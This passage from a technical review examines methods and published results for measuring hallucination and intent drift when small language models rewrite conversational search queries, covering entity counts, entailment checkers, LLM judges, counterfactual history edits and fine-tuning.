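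Zheng and colleagues applied a narrower count to query rewriting. They used spaCy, a standard language-processing library, to extract the names from each rewrite. Let N be the number of names in a rewrite, M the number of those that are absent from the history, and K the number that come only from the passage known to be correct or from the expected answer. They then averaged K ÷ M and K ÷ N over all rewrites. Both averages were about 6% for human rewrites and for GPT-4o rewrites made from the conversation alone, and about 10% when GPT-4o also received the passage and the answer. (The published table appears to have the two labels the wrong way round, since K ÷ N can never exceed K ÷ M, but the figures differ by less than a point.)

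This count measures only leaked answers, which are one part of hallucination. If the correct passage names the National Theatre, a rewrite that adds that name is counted, but one that wrongly adds the Royal Court is not, because that name appears in neither the passage nor the answer. As defined, the count also checks names against the history but not the current query, so a name the user has just typed could count as leaked. This may explain part of the 6% for human rewrites.

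Checking only for added names also misses other invented content. Zerhoudi, Kostric and Mitrović (2026), in *Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search*, give the example of a user who says "I mean black garlic." Rewriting this as "how to use black garlic in gourmet cooking" invents a purpose but adds no names. Counting all content words (everything except function words such as "the" and "of") would flag "gourmet" and "cooking".

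But it would also flag "premiere" in the harmless *Arcadia* rewrite. A more lenient program could accept words with similar meanings by comparing their learned vectors, but *Travesties* and *Arcadia* probably have similar vectors too, because both are Stoppard plays.

Counts of this kind cannot detect a wrong referent taken from the conversation. If a user who has been discussing *Hamlet* asks about "the Stoppard play", the rewrite "When was *Hamlet* first performed?" has a hallucination ratio of zero. The rewrite "When did Tom Stoppard write the play *Arcadia*?" also has a ratio of zero, although it drifts from the user's intent. Word counts are therefore best used as a first filter that takes little compute. When preparing training data from Chinese search logs, for example, Ren and colleagues discarded candidate rewrites whose new characters overlapped too little with the user's recent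 activity, and had language models examine the rest.

### Entailment and question answering

An entailment model takes a document and a claim, and predicts whether the document supports the claim. Here the document would be the conversation. But a rewrite is a question, and a question claims nothing outright, so a program or a language model first has to turn it into statements. Some of these are presuppositions, which have to be true for the question to make sense. Others describe what the user wants. The National Theatre rewrite yields at least three:

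- Tom Stoppard wrote the play *Arcadia*.
- The National Theatre in London has staged *Arcadia*.
- The user wants to know when *Arcadia* was first performed there.

The conversation supports only the first. Checking presuppositions alone would miss the error, because the *Hamlet* rewrite presupposes only that someone has performed *Hamlet*, and a conversation about a production of it supports that. The error shows up in the statement "The user wants to know when *Hamlet* was first performed." Statements about what the user wants can also reveal intent drift. The score for a rewrite can be the share of its statements that the conversation supports, or it can be pass or fail, where a single unsupported statement means a fail.

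The usual measure of such checkers is balanced accuracy, the average of two success rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims accepted ÷ all supported claims + unsupported claims rejected ÷ all unsupported claims)

LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for checkers, has 29,320 test claims, mostly sentences from summaries and answers, each with a source document and a human label. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before its verdict. It scored 78.1%, against 77.4% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. A version trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026, a 9-billion-parameter checker scored 77.8% and the best single model, with 27 billion parameters,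 scored 79.5%. Small checkers are nearly as accurate as large ones on this benchmark.

These checkers may be less accurate on rewrites. None of the benchmark's 11 datasets contains rewritten queries. The closest are probably the summaries of interviews and meetings, where the 9-billion-parameter checker scored 72.5% on interviews and 79.7% on meetings. Rao and colleagues trained their model on the benchmark's development set, and its score fell to 64.7% on scientific claims, where MiniCheck scored 50%.

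The balance between the two kinds of error also matters. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial checkers that each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. Imagine using one of them on 1,000 rewrites, of which 50 contain an unsupported addition. At those rates it would flag about 34 of the 50, but also about 104 of the 950 faithful rewrites. The reported hallucination rate would be 13.8% when the true rate is 5%, and three-quarters of the flagged rewrites would be fine. A researcher who knows the checker's error rates can correct the total:

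true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With these numbers, (0.138 − 0.11) ÷ (0.67 − 0.11) gives back 0.05. The correction works only if the researcher measured the error rates on similar rewrites, and it doesn't show which rewrites are bad.

Rao and colleagues found that their checker's most common error on LLM-AggreFact was accepting a claim because it reused the document's wording. This is a serious weakness for scoring rewrites, because a wrong referent taken from the history by definition reuses the conversation's wording. Checkers are also poor at naming the type of error. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that two checkers built for this purpose correctly labelled only 21% and 24% of coreference errors in a benchmark of summaries, and about 10% of errors involving content from outside the source. A researcher could not rely on them to count wrong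 referents and invented details separately.

In a question-answering check, a program writes a short question about each detail in the rewrite, and a model answers it from the conversation alone. The score is the share of answers that match the rewrite. For the National Theatre rewrite, the questions might be "Which play is the user asking about?" and "Which theatre is the user asking about?" The conversation gives *Arcadia* for the first and nothing for the second, so the rewrite scores 0.5. This check handles wrong referents better than entailment, because the model has to work out the referent without seeing the rewriter's choice. But it misses any detail that the program doesn't ask about, and a model that remembers where *Arcadia* opened may answer "the National Theatre" even though the conversation never mentions it.

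### Language models as judges

A general language model can score faithfulness in one step if its prompt contains the history, the query, the rewrite and a rubric (written rules for the verdict). *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives a rubric for finding hallucinations in conversations between users and AI agents. Under this rubric, the model must quote the exact words that are wrong, may not mark a whole turn as one error, and can answer "uncertain".

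A rubric for rewrites could also require the judge to quote the words in the conversation that support each added detail. A simple program could then confirm that the quotation exists. The rubric should count even a true detail as unsupported if the conversation doesn't contain it. Otherwise a judge may rely on theatre history to reject the Royal Court and accept the National Theatre.

The reported hallucination rate depends on the denominator. Ren and colleagues divide the number of rewrites with unsupported additions by the number of test queries that needed a rewrite. A model that rewrites only half of those queries, and makes unsupported additions in 4% of those rewrites, gets a rate of 2%. Additions to queries that needed no rewrite don't count. The rate is easier to interpret alongside the share of queries that the model rewrote.

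Several judges can vote. When Ren and colleagues screened training data, they kept a candidate only if at least two of three models agreed that it preserved the user's intent and added useful information, and at least two of three agreed that the context supported the added detail. An isolated mention of the detail in the user's history was not enough. If each judge catches a given error with probability p, and the judges err independently, a majority of three catches it with probability

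p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If the checkers that caught 67% of unsupported claims voted, they would catch about 74%. By the same formula, their false alarms would fall from 11% to about 3%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Three judges trained on text about the *Arcadia* premiere may all fail to flag the theatre as unsupported.

The voting rule also affects which errors get through. Hobbs and Hinson's system counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Compared with the strictest of its three models alone, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. They chose this rule because false alarms waste reviewers' time, but missing unsupported claims may matter more when measuring hallucination.

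### Human raters and chance agreement

Researchers still test automatic judges against human raters, but the question the raters answer matters. In both papers by Cao and colleagues, three raters compared 50 pairs of rewrites and chose the better one in each. The raters liked the fluency of BART's rewrites, and BART did surprisingly well even though many of its rewrites didn't meet the requirements of the task. An invented detail can make a query more fluent, so asking which rewrite is better is a poor test of faithfulness. A better procedure would have each rater mark unsupported words and look for their source, using the same rubric as the automatic judge.

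Percentage agreement between a judge and a person can be misleading when errors are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both gave their verdicts at random, each using every verdict as often as they usually do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

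Suppose a person and an automatic judge each flag five of 100 rewrites, but only two are the same. They agree on those two and on the 92 that neither flagged, so the observed agreement is 94%. But two raters who each flagged 5% at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and here it is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. The low value is appropriate because the judge missed three of the five rewrites that the person flagged. Ren and colleagues report a very high kappa of 0.919 for their judge against human review.

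A high kappa shows that the judge and the person apply the same standard, but both could still be wrong, for instance if neither notices a wrong referent. The kappa also applies only to the kind of output they rated. A judge tested on a large model's rewrites, which may contain few invented details, could do worse on a small model's.

### Changing the conversation

All the methods so far examine one rewrite of one conversation. Another way to test whether a rewriter uses the history is to edit the history and run the rewriter again. If *Arcadia* and Tom Stoppard become *Top Girls* and Caryl Churchill throughout, the rewrite should become "When was Caryl Churchill's play *Top Girls* first performed?" A rewriter that adds "at the National Theatre" to both versions is repeating a learned association, since neither history mentions the theatre. If the edit instead removes the title and the author,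 the rewriter should leave the reference unresolved.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, turned this idea into a benchmark for question answering. Each item has one question and two nearly identical contexts, only one of which contains the key information needed to answer it. Zhang and colleagues replaced, removed or blurred the crucial facts in existing question-answering datasets. Two postgraduate students checked the contexts that a language model had altered. The benchmark has 3,344 pairs, including 791 in which the sufficient context contradicts real-world knowledge.

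The prompt tells the model to answer only from the context, or else to reply that it doesn't know. A judge model then sorts each response into correct (C), wrong (W) or "I don't know" (IDK). Let y⁺ be the response with the sufficient context and y⁻ the response with the insufficient one. The main measures are:

over-answering = P(y⁻ is C or W)

over-abstention = P(y⁺ is IDK)

leakage = P(y⁻ is C)

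decision accuracy = P(y⁺ is C or W, and y⁻ is IDK)

strict accuracy = P(y⁺ is C, and y⁻ is IDK)

Of these, leakage reveals the most about hallucination. A model that gives the right answer when the context doesn't contain it has probably remembered it. Zhang and colleagues found some leakage in all 39 models they tested, and in most model families, larger models leaked more.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Correct with sufficient context | Strict accuracy |
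|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.2% | 10.8% | 53.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 8.7% | 65.3% | 33.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 37.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4% | 26.6% | 64.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 78.4% | 64.4% |

Testing each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient context reveals failures that separate tests miss. Qwen3 1.7B answered 53.5% of questions correctly with the sufficient context and abstained on 51.8% with the insufficient one, but it did both for the same question only 26.3% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B had almost the same strict accuracy, but Llama answered too often and Olmo too rarely. Of the 39 models, 35 over-answered more than they over-abstained.

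Using the same question in both contexts also keeps a model from judging whether a question is answerable by the kind of dataset it comes from. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answerable questions from one kind of dataset and unanswerable questions from another, and the model seems to have learned this shortcut. It answered when it should have abstained 63.4% of the time on the first kind, and abstained when it should have answered 61.7% of the time on the second.

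A version for rewriters would need some changes. Each item would consist of a context-dependent query, a history that identifies the referent, and an edited history that doesn't. With the original history, the correct output is a faithful rewrite that names the referent. With the edited one, it is the unchanged query, or a rewrite that adds only what the history still supports. If the edit removes the title but keeps the playwright, "When was Tom Stoppard's play first performed?" is faithful. The measures become:

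over-rewriting = P(the rewrite from the edited history names a specific referent)

over-preservation = P(the rewrite from the original history leaves the reference open)

leakage = P(the rewrite from the edited history names the original referent)

strict accuracy = P(faithful and complete with the original history, and nothing invented with the edited one)

If the history mentions only Stoppard and the rewriter returns *Arcadia*, it has guessed, and the leakage measure would count that guess even though it is correct. Swapping the referent in the history provides one more measure, the share of rewrites that name the new referent and not the old one.

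The edits must replace every mention of the original title, because a single leftover mention would make a guess look like a faithful rewrite. They can also make a conversation implausible, which might lead a model that silently corrects false statements to change details it would otherwise have left alone. Editing the referent tests only the referent, so finding other invented details, such as a date or a theatre, still requires a judge or a word count for each rewrite.

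### Search quality and faithfulness

Markowski, Wojtasik and colleagues (2026), in *Could You Elaborate?*, evaluated query rewriting from several angles. They built 310 Polish conversations about university regulations, with human-checked standalone versions of the follow-up questions. Six models rewrote the questions. They had between 11 and about 120 billion parameters, so none was small by the usual standard for rewriters. Some methods produced an ordinary rewritten question, while others produced a pseudo-passage, a made-up answer or regulation to use as the search query.

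None of the three measures needs a list of the correct documents. The first uses learned vectors to check whether rewriting brought the user's question q closer in meaning to the checked question g, where r is the rewrite:

change in similarity = cos(r, g) − cos(q, g)

The second takes the top five documents that the rewrite retrieves and averages their relevance to the checked question, as scored by a reranker, a model that rates how well a document fits a query:

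reranker support = (1/5) × [R(g, d₁) + … + R(g, d₅)]

For the third score, four large language models answered the checked question from the retrieved documents and cited the ones they used. The citation score is (n − n̄) ÷ n̄, averaged over the test questions, where n is the number of citations for one method and n̄ is the average over all methods.

These measures gave conflicting results for pseudo-passages, which here were invented regulations. Rewriting the question from the full conversation raised similarity by 0.06 to 0.12, depending on the model, while the invented regulations lowered it by 0.08 to 0.11. But when the system used the retriever alone, the invented regulations led to an average of 1.36 citations per answer, compared with 0.85 for the checked question. When a reranker reordered the results, the average rose to 1.57 for the checked question and fell to 0.69 for the invented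 regulations. Markowski and colleagues conclude that similarity alone is a misleading guide to retrieval.

None of the three measures checks for invented content. The reranker and the answering models receive the checked question, not the rewrite, so invented content affects their scores only by changing which documents are retrieved. A rewrite that includes an invented regulation scores well if it retrieves useful documents, whether or not the regulation's content is true. Similarity does depend on the text of the rewrite, but only as a whole. Zheng and colleagues compared original queries, human rewrites and two kinds of GPT-4o rewrite, and found average similarities between 0.965 and 0.969. They took this as a sign that rewriting preserved the user's intent. But human rewriting also raised the search score (MRR@5) on TopiOCQA from 9.2 to 37.7. Since the similarity measure barely reflects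 changes that improved search this much, it is unlikely to detect a single invented detail, such as a theatre.

Search scores can even rise as faithfulness falls. When GPT-4o received the correct passage and the answer along with the conversation, its MRR@5 rose from 43.4 to 61.3, while the share of leaked names grew from about 6% to 10%. Search measures can also rank rewriters differently. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared a rewriter that only resolves references with an earlier one that added more context. The minimal rewriter had a slightly higher nDCG@10 (0.231 against 0.221) but much lower recall, the share of relevant passages found in the first 1,000 results (0.448 against 0.581). No independent annotators checked the minimal rewriter's accuracy.

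An unfaithful rewrite can still lead to a correct answer, so an evaluation that checks only the answers can miss it. In *Deep Interaction* (2026), a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model rewrote users' corrections to another model's reasoning on exam questions. GPT-4o judged 79 of 617 rewrites unfaithful, but 55 of those 79 still led to a corrected answer.

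## How often small rewriters invent content, and what it costs

Few studies have counted how often small rewriters add unsupported content. Ren and colleagues at Tencent published the most detailed count in October 2026. They tested models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, and three larger ones, on short-video search queries from WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The models use a record of the user's earlier searches, clicks and viewing, rather than a conversation, to work out, for instance, whether someone who types "crepe cake" wants to bake one or to watch people eat one.

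### What counted as an error

Ren and colleagues took their test queries from three days of search logs. In 12,528 cases, the user clicked on nothing after the first query, searched again in different words and then watched a video for more than ten seconds. The second query shows what the user meant by the first, so it serves as the reference rewrite. Another 7,168 queries needed no rewrite, either because they had already led the user to a video or because the history did not justify a change. For each query, the rewriter returns either a new query or a marker that leaves the original unchanged.

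The judge had to separate hallucination from intent drift. Suppose the user has recently searched for videos of people eating cake, and watched recipe videos earlier. "Crepe cake eating videos" is a correct rewrite, "how to make crepe cake" is intent drift, and "dairy-free crepe cake recipe" is a hallucination, because nothing in the history mentions dairy. The dairy-free query also drifts from the user's intent, but the judge assigns each faulty rewrite to only one category, and hallucination takes precedence.

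A viewing history gives looser support for added words than a conversation does. In one case from the live system, a user who had watched job notices from other employers searched for Hangzhou Foreign Languages School, and the model added "recruitment". Ren and colleagues list this as an improvement. A similar addition by a conversational rewriter would be hard to defend, such as adding "at the National Theatre" to a question about *Arcadia* because the user had earlier asked about a different play there.

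The rewrites are also very short, averaging about eight tokens, so they have less room for invented details than a full question does. But users usually name what they are asking about in a conversation, while a viewing history gives only indirect evidence of it. The same models could therefore invent details more or less often when rewriting conversational queries.

### How well the judge was tested

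A large language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judged the rewrites with access to what the user did before and after the query, including the reworded search. Ren and colleagues tested the judge by having people review 500 randomly chosen outputs. Its verdicts matched the reviewers' on 96.6% of them, which corresponds to the kappa of 0.919 given earlier. All 500 outputs came from a large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the agreement may not hold for outputs from small models.

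The two figures also reveal something about what the reviewers were judging. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

pₑ = 1 − (1 − pₒ) ÷ (1 − κ) = 1 − 0.034 ÷ 0.081 ≈ 0.58

Two raters would agree this often by chance if each accepted about 70% of the outputs, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The judge accepted a rewrite from Gemini for about 70% of the queries that needed one. The kappa therefore seems to measure agreement on whether an output was good overall, not on whether it contained an unsupported addition. At Gemini's measured hallucination rate of 0.78%, 500 outputs would contain about four hallucinations, so the judge could have missed all four and still agreed with people 96.6% of the time.

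### The measured rates

Ren and colleagues compared their system, WeFair, with two others they retrained on the same search logs. WeWrite is Tencent's earlier rewriter, and AWHCP is a method from online shopping. They gave the general-purpose models only a prompt. All rates are percentages of the 12,528 queries that needed a rewrite, and the last column gives the share for which the model's rewrite matched the user's intent.

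| Rewriter | Written reasoning | Hallucination | Intent drift | Accepted rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeFair 0.8B | None | 1.79% | 9.45% | 76.9% |
| WeFair 2B | None | 2.43% | 5.36% | 84.0% |
| WeFair 4B | None | 2.17% | 6.03% | 83.9% |
| WeFair 2B, reasoning version | Short | 2.33% | 7.25% | 81.1% |
| WeFair 4B, reasoning version | Short | 2.64% | 6.91% | 81.3% |
| WeWrite 0.8B | None | 5.47% | 13.34% | 66.8% |
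| WeWrite 2B | None | 6.39% | 16.45% | 68.6% |
| WeWrite 4B | None | 3.83% | 15.88% | 70.4% |
| AWHCP 2B | Short | 7.28% | 14.88% | 65.8% |
| AWHCP 8B | Short | 6.70% | 13.34% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 1.92% | 6.13% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | 1.77% | 5.09% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Long | 1.67% | 4.28% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 0.78% | 4.16% | 70.4% |

Intent drift was more common than hallucination for every model, usually at least twice as common. Checking only for content in the rewrite that was absent from the history would therefore have missed most of these errors.

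Drift may be less common in conversations, which contain fewer unrelated interests than a month of video watching. But the two kinds of error need different remedies. For instance, restricting a model to words from the history would prevent the dairy-free recipe but not the ordinary one.

### Training and model size

Among the small models, the training method affected the hallucination rate more than the number of parameters did. At 2 billion parameters, the rate was 2.43% for WeFair, 6.39% for WeWrite and 7.28% for AWHCP. Within each method, larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. The 8-billion-parameter AWHCP model hallucinated more than three times as often as the WeFair model one-tenth its size.

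The smallest WeFair model had the lowest hallucination rate of the small models, but its drift rate was much higher than the 2-billion model's. It may copy more from the history, which keeps out invented details but sometimes brings in the wrong interest. The 0.64-point gap between the hallucination rates of the smallest and 2-billion models is too large to be sampling error with this many test queries, although a second training run might have given different results. The 0.26-point gap between the 2- and 4-billion models could easily be chance. Those two models also come from different generations of Qwen, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

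Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced WeWrite in *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting in Video Search*. Its training rewards rewrites that resemble the user's own next query and gives a bonus for queries that other people often search for. The last stage of WeFair's training rewards only exact matches. Cheng, Wang and colleagues warned that rewriting indiscriminately causes intent drift. A search for "air fryer", for example, should not change because the user watches a lot of entertainment. But when Ren and colleagues retrained WeWrite, its 4-billion-parameter version left unchanged only 20% of the queries that needed no rewrite.

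The original evaluation of WeWrite measured how similar its rewrites were to the user's next query, so it could not show how often WeWrite invented content. By that measure, 58.3% of the 4-billion-parameter model's rewrites were accurate, compared with 30.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with examples in its prompt.

The comparison between methods calls for caution because the people who built WeFair also retrained its competitors and selected the test queries with the same filters as the training data. Ren and colleagues had to adapt AWHCP a good deal. They replaced its product search with a word-matching index of video titles and took quality labels from a 27-billion-parameter model, whereas the original also used expert reviewers. The AWHCP figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the original works in a shop. The WeWrite comparison is more reliable, since five people worked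 on both Tencent papers and presumably knew how to train the older system.

Every small model in the test had been trained for the task, so the results also leave out ordinary chat models prompted to rewrite, which is the case many developers face. Such models may differ greatly from one another. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) reports hallucination rates from 8% for Qwen3.5 models to 61% for Llama 3 on a different task, turning deployment requests into technical specifications.

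### Reasoning before rewriting

Having the trained WeFair models write out their reasoning before the query had no consistent effect on hallucination. The rate fell by 0.10 points at 2 billion parameters and rose by 0.47 at 4 billion. Intent drift rose at both sizes. Reasoning first might help a model avoid details that have no source, but it may also have given these models more opportunity to connect the query to something irrelevant in the history. Ren and colleagues did not test whether it did.

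Reasoning helped the untrained Qwen3.8-27B more. With reasoning, it rewrote 80% of the queries that needed rewriting, up from 61%, and its hallucination and drift rates both fell slightly. But it wrote about 1,000 tokens and took 61 seconds per query, compared with 1.1 seconds without reasoning. WeFair 2B took 0.8 seconds with reasoning and 0.3 without. These results don't justify the extra delay for a small model with suitable training.

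### What the hallucination rate leaves out

The published rates favour models that often leave a query unchanged when it needed a rewrite. Dividing by the share of those queries that the model actually rewrote corrects for this:

hallucination per rewrite = published rate ÷ share of queries rewritten

For WeFair 2B this gives 2.43% ÷ 0.9451, or about 2.6%. For Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning it gives 1.92% ÷ 0.6113, or about 3.1%. The larger model has the lower published rate, but it is more likely to invent something when it rewrites a query.

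| Rewriter | Share rewritten, of queries that needed it | Published hallucination rate | Hallucination per rewrite | Share rewritten, of queries that did not need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 0.78% | 1.0% | 46% |
| WeFair 0.8B | 91.2% | 1.79% | 2.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 79.8% | 1.77% | 2.2% | 60% |
| WeFair 4B | 94.1% | 2.17% | 2.3% | 45% |
| WeFair 2B | 94.5% | 2.43% | 2.6% | 47% |
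| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 61.1% | 1.92% | 3.1% | 37% |
| WeWrite 2B | 95.8% | 6.39% | 6.7% | 90% |
| AWHCP 8B | 94.6% | 6.70% | 7.1% | 87% |

The correction narrows the gap between WeFair and the large models, but Gemini still hallucinated less than half as often as WeFair 2B. The two models' corrected rates of intent drift are nearly equal, at 5.4% and 5.7%.

The judge flagged only about 1% of Gemini's rewrites, so it wrongly flagged at most about 1% of them. If its false-alarm rate is similar for small models, false alarms could explain a good part of WeFair's 2 to 3% but only a small part of the 7% for WeWrite and AWHCP. Any hallucinations the judge missed would make all the true rates higher.

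A larger gap in the measurement, visible in the last column of the table, is that it doesn't count additions to queries that needed no rewrite. WeFair 2B rewrote about 3,340 of these queries and about 11,840 that did need a rewrite. In some of the 3,340, the user's next search introduced a detail that the history did not support. A model that rewrites one of these has no good source for an addition, so it may be especially likely to invent one.

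WeFair 2B produced about 304 counted hallucinations in roughly 15,180 rewrites, but the count leaves out any in needless rewrites. Its overall rate would be 2.0% if none of the needless rewrites contained an unsupported addition, and 24% if all of them did. The same calculation for Gemini gives a range of 0.8% to 26%. The true rates are probably nearer the lower ends, because a needless rewrite can also repeat something from the history or just change the wording. But the published figures don't establish which model has the lower overall rate.

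This matters more when most questions in a conversation are already complete, as in MTRAG, where 120 of the 675 later turns depended on context. A rewriter that rewrote each kind of question as often as WeFair 2B did on video queries would rewrite about 113 MTRAG questions that needed it and 259 that did not. A hallucination rate of the kind published would cover only the first group, which is less than a third of the rewrites.

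### What happens after a bad rewrite

WeFair 2B now runs in WeChat's video search, which handles over 100 million queries a day, and it rewrites about 42% of the queries it receives. If it receives all of them and 2.6% of its rewrites contain an unsupported addition, it produces about a million such rewrites a day. Each does limited harm because the search engine keeps the original query and adds the rewrite as a second one. A conversational system that sends only the rewrite to the retriever lacks this protection.

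In a ten-day live test, WeFair replaced WeWrite for some users. When results came from a cache, as in WeWrite's design, clicks rose by 1.95% and users reworded their searches 1.63% less often. These figures don't measure faithfulness, and WeFair also produced more good rewrites and left more queries unchanged than WeWrite did, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from inventing less content.

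*Deep Interaction* allows a more direct comparison, although its 7-billion-parameter model rewrote corrections to reasoning on exam questions, not search queries. Unfaithful rewrites led to a corrected answer in 69.6% of cases (55 of 79) and faithful ones in 89.0% (479 of 538), so failures were nearly three times as common after an unfaithful rewrite. Difficult questions may have caused some of this difference, since they could make both the rewrite and the answer more likely to go wrong.

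Across all 617 cases, the success rate was 86.5%. It would have been 89.0% if the unfaithful rewrites had done as well as the faithful ones, so unfaithfulness lowered the success rate by at most about 2.5 percentage points. In a separate test on the same exam questions, leaving out the rewriting step reduced successful corrections by 17.6%, so an imperfect rewriter was still much better than none. However, the user's edited text in that task was long and repetitive, so there was a lot to gain from rewriting it.

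Rewriting has less to offer when a question is already complete. In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite questions from 13 standard datasets in five fixed styles and then answer its own rewrites. Without rewriting, average accuracy was 68.1%. Paraphrasing and simplifying made almost no difference. Accuracy fell to 66.1% when GPT-4o spelled out vague references, to 65.8% when it defined technical terms, and to 61.9% when it added relevant names and attributes. On one set of science questions, adding names and attributes reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 55.3%.

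The styles that added information did worse than those that only changed the wording, as one would expect if some of the additions were wrong or distracting. But Cho and colleagues did not check the rewrites for unsupported content, and they use "hallucination" to mean wrong answers. GPT-4o is also not a small model, and the questions had no conversation history to help resolve a vague reference. The result is best read as a warning about rewriting questions that are already clear.

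Cho and colleagues also chose questions whose answers were unusually sensitive to wording. GPT-4o had answered each one correctly as originally worded but had failed on one to three of five rewordings. On these, a program that learned which rewriting style suited each question raised accuracy to 76.6%. In early trials with the original wording, rewriting seldom helped, and the program usually learned to leave the question unchanged.

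### Small models as rewriters and as chatbots

In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) took real conversations in which a user was unhappy with a chatbot's reply, had a model rewrite the message that led to it, and generated a new reply. GPT-4o then judged which reply was better, which doesn't measure whether the rewrite was faithful to the original message.

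| Rewriter | Model that wrote the new reply | New reply better | New reply worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6% | 19.1% |
| Ministral 3B | Ministral 3B | 42.6% | 56.7% |
| Ministral 3B | GPT-4o | 66.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 36.5% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | 58.9% | 40.5% |

The new reply was usually worse when a small model both rewrote the message and answered it, but usually better when GPT-4o answered the same rewrites. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that small models can be good rewriters even if they are weak chatbots, but acknowledge that part of the improvement came from GPT-4o's strength at answering. To separate that from the effect of the rewriting, they would have needed GPT-4o's answers to the original messages as well.

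The rewriters are easier to compare in the rows where GPT-4o wrote the reply. In those rows, replacing GPT-4o as the rewriter with Ministral 3B lowered the share of better replies by about 13 percentage points, and replacing it with Llama 3 8B lowered it by 21. Ministral 3B was the better rewriter despite being smaller, another sign that size is a poor guide to quality among small models.

The prompt in this study let the rewriter add information that was not in the conversation, but told it to list the assumptions behind any additions. Human reviewers, who had also co-written the paper, found assumptions in 74 of 100 rewritten conversations and considered them very plausible in 65% of those cases. One assumption, in a rewrite that led to a worse reply, was that the user had Excel 2016. If the conversation never mentioned a version, adding that detail to a search query would be unsupported,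 even if it was plausible.

The figure of 74% is not comparable with WeFair's rates, because Sarkar and colleagues counted assumptions, which do not always appear as words in the rewrite, and their prompt invited them. But it shows how common additions can become when the instructions permit them. The same reviewers thought that 74% of the rewrites clearly kept the user's intent and that only 5% mostly failed to, so a rewrite can seem faithful to that intent while containing details the user never gave. The reviewers found no clear relationship between how reasonable an assumption was and whether the new reply was better.

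## Fine-tuning on example rewrites

The usual way to turn a small model into a rewriter is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it on thousands of conversations, each paired with the rewrite it should produce. WeFair's training also begins with SFT. SFT is good at teaching a model what a rewrite looks like. Whether the model also learns to add nothing depends on the examples, because the people and models that write them sometimes add details.

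### What the model learns from an example

Each example has an input, made up of the history C and the current query q, and a target, the reference rewrite r. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss:

loss = −log p(r | C, q) = −log p(r₁ | C, q) − log p(r₂ | C, q, r₁) − … − log p(rₙ | C, q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

The loss would be zero if the model gave every target token a probability of 1. At each position, training raises the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The tokens the model predicts worst therefore have the most influence on training.

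Updating every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Where the original model uses a matrix of weights W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. A developer can switch the added weights on for rewriting and off for answering, so one model can do both jobs. IBM's rewriting add-on for Granite works this way. LoRA reduces the resources needed for training, but it uses the same loss, so any fault in the targets affects it too.

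SFT should remove errors that never occur in the targets. If no target begins with "Sure, here is the rewritten query" or "*Arcadia* was first performed in", every example makes these openings less likely. Clean targets also teach the model when to stop. If the target has a question mark after "first performed", training lowers the probability of "at", which would lead the model to name a theatre.

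A model can learn the format and still pick the wrong referent. It may also learn to rewrite every query, since about nine in ten reference rewrites in QReCC differ from the original question. Ren and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning alone, their 2-billion-parameter model left only 25% of the queries that needed no rewrite unchanged.

### Small models against ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT Versus Modest Large Language Models*, Rocchietti, Rulli and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six open models on QReCC: Flan-T5 Large (780 million parameters) and XL (about 3 billion), Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B, and Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion. They compared these with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, which received a prompt and examples but no fine-tuning. The test conversations came from CAsT 2019 and 2020, and the scores measure only search quality.

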